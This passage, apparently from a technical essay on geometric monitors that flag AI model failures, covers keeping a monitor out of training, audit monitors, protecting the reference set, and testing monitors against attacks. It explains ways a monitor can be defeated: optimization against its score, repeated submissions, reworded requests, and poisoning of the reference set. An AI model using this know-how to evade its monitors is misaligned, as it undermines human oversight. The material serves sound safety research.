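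Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, which may be why detectors often work on benchmarks. But all these theorems concern unfamiliar inputs. A wrong answer to a familiar question violates the assumption of no overlap, so the positive results do not apply to it.

### Keeping the monitor out of training

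No geometric score is known to have a necessary link to failure, so a monitor's builders have to protect its score from optimization. The model's developer should not use the monitor's alarms as a training penalty or to choose between versions of the model.

Meinke and colleagues ran into this problem on a small scale. Their familiarity network has an offset that raises or lowers all its estimates. If training could change it, training would raise the offset to make the classifier more confident on normal images, and the guarantee would be lost. They therefore freeze the familiarity network before training the classifier. Training the two parts entirely separately lowered the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 images only slightly, from 0.461 to 0.447.

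A developer can also reserve another monitor for audits. It has to make different mistakes from the one in use, which rules out many pairs of distance scores. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who keeps submitting new versions of the model may get a bad one approved, just as someone who keeps rewording a request may get past a monitor. The auditors should therefore record every attempt and limit how much they tell the people who train the model.

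The reference set needs protection too, because it defines what counts as normal. If $k = 1$, a single bad example can make everything near it look safe, while $k = 20$ requires twenty. If a system automatically adds every input that raises no alarm, it will also add the failures it missed and become more likely to miss similar ones. Each addition should pass an independent check, and the builder should keep old versions of the set to undo mistakes.

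A serious objection to this separation is that ignoring a flaw found by a monitor leaves users with a worse model. Holding a monitor back also lets more failures go undetected. If two monitors each catch 80 percent of failures and their misses are independent, they catch 96 percent together, so leaving one switched off lowers the detection rate by 16 percentage points.

Developers can avoid most of that loss by running the monitor in deployment but keeping it out of training. The monitor can stop outputs or send them to a person, while the training team sees only a summary. When an alarm exposes a flaw, developers can look for the cause and fix it, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun. Such fixes still put some pressure on the monitor, but much less than penalising its score during training would. A developer who does train on a signal should no longer count it as independent evidence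 that the model is safe.

### Tests that could show a monitor works

In a convincing test, the monitor's builder fixes the layer, the number of neighbours and the threshold before anyone sees the test data, then reports the share of failures the monitor caught and the share of good outputs it flagged. The failures should include mistakes the model made by itself, since answers altered by researchers may be easier to spot. There should also be enough failures to estimate how many the monitor would catch in general. If it catches all of 29 independent failures, its builder can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of failures of that kind.

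A geometric score and plain confidence should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose each flags 1 percent of good outputs. Of 100 failures, confidence catches 60 and the geometric score catches 50, with 45 caught by both. Using the two together catches 65 failures, but may flag up to 2 percent of good outputs. If confidence alone catches 68 at a 2 percent false-alarm rate, the geometric score adds nothing. If a second model checks the alarms, the test should cover the whole system, because that model may dismiss real failures.

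People who know every detail of the monitor should also try to defeat it. An earlier paper had reported near-perfect robustness for two methods of training models to detect unfamiliar images. Meinke and colleagues retested models trained with these methods. One CIFAR-10 model had an AUROC of 0.996 on unaltered images of house numbers. A stronger search found alterations that the original tests had missed, even though it was limited to smaller ones than the earlier paper had allowed, and the AUROC fell to 0.086.

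A certified model can help check the strength of such a search. On the models of Meinke and colleagues, the AUROC under the strongest attack was never more than 0.014 above the proven lower limit in the main comparison, so the search had come close to the worst possible case. If it had stopped far above the limit, either the search or the proof would have been weak, and a failed attack on another model would have been weaker evidence of robustness.

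None of the geometric scores discussed so far has gone through all of these tests. A monitor that passes them has passed only for the version of the model it was tested on. After the model is updated, resetting the threshold on normal inputs restores the false-alarm rate but doesn't show whether the monitor still catches failures. The builder has to measure its detection rate again and repeat the deliberate attacks, because the monitor may be easier to defeat on the new version even if scores on ordinary inputs look the same.
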